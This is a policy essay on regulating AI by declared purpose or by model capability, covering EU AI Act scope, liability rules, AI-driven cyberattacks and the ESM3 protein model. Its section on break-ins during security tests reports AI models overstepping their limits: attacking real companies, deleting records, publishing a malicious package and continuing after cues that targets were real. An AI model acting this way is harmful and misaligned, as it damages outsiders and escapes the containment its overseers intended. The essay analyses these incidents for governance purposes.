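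Monitoring after release can make up for some of the limits of testing beforehand, and it works well for mistakes that users notice and can undo. But if a chatbot gives a plausible but wrong dose and the user never finds out, the company probably won't either. Monitoring also finds failures after they have happened to customers, so it is a poor substitute for testing when one failure could kill someone.

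### Narrow failures and general benefits

A system with a single purpose can still be unsafe for some of the people who might use it. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* reports that transcription tools are most accurate for a fairly narrow range of standard American English accents. Khlaaf's own example of a hazard is a skin cancer classifier that could miss cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresented them.

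These failures count against the argument only in its careless form, which treats a narrow task as enough. They support Khlaaf's version, which would require the classifier's maker to state which skin tones it had tested the classifier on, so that a hospital could see the gap before buying. The harder problem is that buyers may ignore the statement, just as employers may ignore a chatbot's terms of service.

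The benefits of general systems are a stronger reason to resist a strict rule. A small museum might use a chatbot to translate its labels, check a grant budget and repair a spreadsheet, and no firm would build and test a separate product for each of those jobs. A ban on untestable products would deprive the museum of this help to prevent harms that mostly occur in other uses.

General products can also drive out narrow ones. Globaia quotes a manager at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, as saying that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although evidence at the time showed that the large models performed poorly in those languages. This is one company's account from 2023, and the models have improved since. But it illustrates that the alternative to a general system is sometimes a narrow one.

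The benefits are also smallest where testing matters most. The New Lines Institute (2026) argues that general-purpose models cannot yet meet the standard for safety-critical work, where failure would harm people or the environment. That suggests requiring Khlaaf's assessment for each use that could do serious harm, and letting the museum continue without one.

This would work only if the chatbot stayed within the uses its maker had assessed. In Weissman and colleagues' medical experiment, the models often failed to do so in emergencies. A company that could not enforce its stated limits would be selling a chatbot that could be used in ways it had not tested.

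## Harms that arise outside any declared use

A rule based on purpose needs somebody to declare what an AI system is for, but some harms involve no such declaration. A model can break into another company's computers while its developer is still testing it. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital won't tell any authority what the model is for. A model that designs proteins may have an honest purpose that legislators never thought to list. Supporters of model-level rules rely heavily on cases like these, although existing law and better defences can also deal with parts of them.

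### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises built by an outside partner. Each exercise placed the model in a fictional scenario with instructions to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

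Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model got into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

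Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It changed its view after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs added that the environment was real. In these replays, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. It also says its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this serious.

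OpenAI had similar problems. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted from late September to 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that the company expected to have to pause again as AI develops. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

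A use-based rule would have done little about this. The tests had no customer, and Annex III of the AI Act does not list security testing among its sensitive uses. The declared purpose of Anthropic's exercises was to measure a model's hacking ability in a simulation, which was lawful and sensible, so a regulator who read the documents would have found nothing to object to.

A model-level rule could have required the developer to check that test environments were isolated, limit which systems a model could contact, and report any escape. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a requirement to check isolation might have been enough to prevent them. But model-level rules can also add to the danger, because they often require developers to test for hacking ability, usually by letting a model attack something with its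 safeguards off. A law that requires such tests should therefore include standards for running them.

A duty to report incidents would have helped only if Anthropic had looked for them. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a break-in from January. Anthropic discovered that one in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by the evaluator METR.

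### How far the AI Act covers models kept in-house

Several provisions of the AI Act exempt some research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

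The exclusion for testing does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. Anthropic's test fits this definition poorly, even though the model attacked real companies, because Anthropic had meant to run a simulation and the test reached the internet by mistake.

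The Act may still cover some of what happens inside a company. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may come from the model's development, as well as from its sale or use. This would make little sense if the provider could ignore everything that happened before release. The provider may also have to notify the European Commission about such a model well before it goes on sale. These duties give the Commission a reasonable argument that the Act covers some of the internal work on models that a developer later sells in the EU.

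The argument is weaker for a model that the developer never sells. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The duties might therefore apply to other internal uses. If a developer keeps its best model private but uses it to write the software behind its public chatbot, the private model is arguably essential to a product. A model that the developer uses only for experiments is not essential to a product, but it could affect people's rights if it broke into accounts that hold personal data.

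Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. She notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's own report, and that whether the Act covers such models matters more as AI systems do more AI research. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and an American developer could also argue that it runs its private models in the United States and has never offered them on the EU market.

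Politicians disagree too. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, discusses the view of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, that the existing Act is sufficient for autonomous agents. Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models developed for internal use in Europe. Their concern is reasonable because the Commission would have to rely on contested readings of the Act when it most needed quick access to a company's records. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

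### Attackers who declare no purpose

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in a post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, of "a marked rise" since September in criminal attacks using what it calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs direct a language model to search a target's exposed systems, try one weakness after another and learn from its failures.

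Developers originally designed software frameworks such as Artex for authorised mock attacks, which help an organisation find its own weaknesses. That declared purpose was true, so a regulator relying on the software's documents would have classified it as defensive. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, and that attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October.

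Attackers who use AI may need little skill. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a health-care organisation in Argentina. According to Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker named the target and asked the model for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

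Adding cyberattacks to a list of high-risk uses would not have stopped this attacker, who was already committing a crime and would not have filed a risk assessment. A use-based rule could do more if it applied to companies that sell attack software. They might have to verify that customers were security professionals with permission to test their targets. But these checks would not stop anyone who obtained a copy elsewhere.

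How much a model-level rule could have done depends on how the attackers got their models. The NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models" and people who illegally resell access to models. A developer that runs its own model can look for resellers' accounts and close them, and a law could require it to try. The developer of an open model has no accounts to close and cannot recall the copies. Loui says many attackers use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

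A requirement to test those models before publication might not have helped either. The NCSC says that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, so a regulator who asked only whether a model made new kinds of attack possible might have approved it. The tools change the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, and it is harder to set a pass mark for those.

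The evidence from November therefore supports restricting models less strongly than the number of attacks might suggest. Later models could change this. The NCSC followed its December warning with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. If a new model can find previously unknown weaknesses, the case for delaying its release, as with Claude Mythos, becomes stronger.

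Some developers already have to look for dangers that arise outside any declared use. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its handling of risks such as cyber offence fits the EU's code of practice and Californian law.

### A protein model that fits neither set of rules

Model-level rules can also miss a dangerous model if the people who write them assume every such model is a chatbot. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. ESM3 relates a protein's chain of amino acids to its shape and biological function. A user supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, so a scientist can screen thousands of candidate designs on a computer before making any of them. The smallest of its three versions is free to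 download for academic research. The two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which filters requests.

ESM3 could help people design vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon. The paper divides that process into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It acknowledges that these are subjective judgements based on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the risk. The paper is therefore better evidence of a gap in the law than of a danger from ESM3.

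The gap begins with the definition of a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can do several tasks, but they all concern proteins. Recital 98 supports including it, since it suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission's 2025 guidelines weigh against including it, because ESM3 does not work with human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of models that normally fall outside the definition.

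The classification matters because only a general-purpose model can count as having systemic risk. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The legislators apparently had biological models in mind, but the Commission cannot apply that criterion to a model until it accepts that the model is general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies that the EU could combine:

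- The Commission could read the definition broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise its guidelines to include models that do many tasks within one specialised field.
- Parliament and the Council could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its export controls.

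Revising the guidelines would be quickest, because they are not binding and the Commission can change them on its own. But removing the language requirement might still leave out the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The guidelines' indicator also includes a threshold of more than 10^23 training operations. The paper gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and reports 771 billion training tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through that data would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The higher figure fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, much better. If so, the downloadable version is far below the threshold, and only a test of what the model can do would cover it.

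The purpose-based part of the Act probably would not cover ESM3 either. None of Annex III's eight areas covers protein design, and the Commission can add uses only within those areas. A company that built ESM3 into a diagnostic test might have a high-risk product under the rules for medical devices, but its duties would concern that test's safety. EU medicines law is not among the product laws in Annex I, so using ESM3 to look for a new drug would not make it high-risk either. The exclusion for scientific research might also exempt the model, though this is less clear for versions that companies can use commercially.

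Legislators could add the design of biological agents to the list of sensitive uses. Listing a use would work better for protein models than for chatbots, because the maker of a protein model cannot plausibly describe it as an office assistant. Once the model was classified as high-risk, its provider would have to plan for foreseeable misuse, which could mean checking who its users are. For a model this specialised, a rule about its purpose and a rule about its capabilities would cover almost the same thing. Legislators would still need to know in advance which specialised fields were dangerous, and to avoid burdening the makers of many harmless biological tools.

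Neither kind of rule would recover copies that people have already downloaded, and prosecution under ordinary law would come too late for the victims of a successful attack. Checks on orders for genetic material could stop an attacker earlier. But if those checks compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, a newly designed sequence might pass. A model like ESM3 could therefore weaken one of the defences that opponents of model-level rules want to rely on.

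### What existing law can do after a break-in

Existing law works best against deliberate criminals. The attacker in the Argentina case broke into a computer system on purpose, and the offence is much the same whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw. The practical problem is finding the attacker, who may be in another country.

The same laws are hard to apply to a developer's failed test because they usually require intent. A 2013 EU directive, for example, requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access to information systems. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have intended to enter a stranger's database. A developer that ignored repeated escapes and ran the same test again would be easier to blame, but a prosecutor would still need to show what a particular person knew.

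A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent, but would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Failing to check the internet connection before telling a model to attack a target looks careless, but the developer and the partner that built the exercise might each blame the other. Courts in some countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, such as the staff time a company spends investigating a break-in. A victim also cannot sue until it knows who entered its systems. Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, but the company took about seven months to discover the January incident.

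The prospect of a lawsuit can still prevent harm. A developer that expects to pay damages for a break-in has a reason to spend money on isolation first. That incentive depends on the chance of a claim and the size of the damages. It would be much weaker for an anonymous criminal with no assets, or for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

### The renewed European debate on liability

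In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The incidents of 2026 revived the subject. According to Jahangir's interview with Uuk, members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss see gaps in the law. They worry that the public and European businesses are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

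The EU's revised Product Liability Directive leaves that gap open. It covers software, and it lets people claim compensation for a defective product put on the market after 9 December 2026 without proving that anyone was careless. But only individuals can claim, and a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market. If an unreleased model deleted a business's records, the business's claim would fail for both reasons.

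Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would not solve the problem either. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems. The Act's list of sensitive uses would therefore again be an obstacle for a company suing over a security test, this time when it asked for the developer's logs. The proposal would also have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but this could help the company only after it had found evidence of fault.

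A new law could make developers strictly liable for damage their models cause to outsiders during tests. Victims would not have to prove that anyone had configured the test carelessly, and developers would pay for the risks they chose to take. Legislators would have to decide whether to include universities and small security firms, which also test models but could not afford large claims. They would also need to add a duty to tell victims about break-ins, because a company that never learns what happened cannot claim compensation.

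### Defences that work whatever the model

As a broader alternative, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that governments should put resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it occurs, ahead of attempts to keep capable models in few hands. They think nobody can reliably identify most risks before people use a technology, and that restricting models creates single points of failure. They favour measures such as gathering better evidence about AI failures, protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening defences against existing threats. They also note that automated tools for finding software flaws have tended to help defenders, who can use them before releasing a product.

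The NCSC's findings support much of this. The agency says good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. He adds that AI is also helping to fix flaws faster, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month.

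A patch protects only organisations that install it. David Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Organisations may well end up with safer systems, but that would do little to help a small hospital that had already lost its patient records.

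Some of these replies work mainly after harm, while others could prevent it.

| Reply | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse law | Deters attackers who expect the police to find them | Punishes deliberate attackers, but rarely fits an accidental break-in |
| Negligence claims | Give developers with money to lose a reason to be careful | Compensate victims who can identify the developer and prove carelessness |
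| Strict liability for tests | Gives a stronger incentive, since careful developers also pay | Compensates victims without proof of carelessness |
| Patches and access controls | Block most of the attacks the NCSC has seen | Limit how far an intruder can go |
| Checks on orders for genetic material | Can stop a weapon before anyone makes it | Help investigators trace a buyer |
| Backups and emergency plans | Do little to stop an attack | Restore services and reduce losses |

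The case for resilience is strongest for harms that people can recover from, such as the deletion of backed-up records. Relying on targets to defend themselves also puts the burden on people who had no part in deciding to train or test the model. The companies that installed the package from PyPI could have checked it more carefully, but Anthropic was better placed to prevent the problem because it could have made sure its model had no internet connection.

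Only the developer or its testing partner can isolate a test, and only the developer can examine a model before publishing its parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened their controls since the break-ins. The law could require such controls without requiring a licence, and the requirement would also apply to developers that have not yet had an incident.
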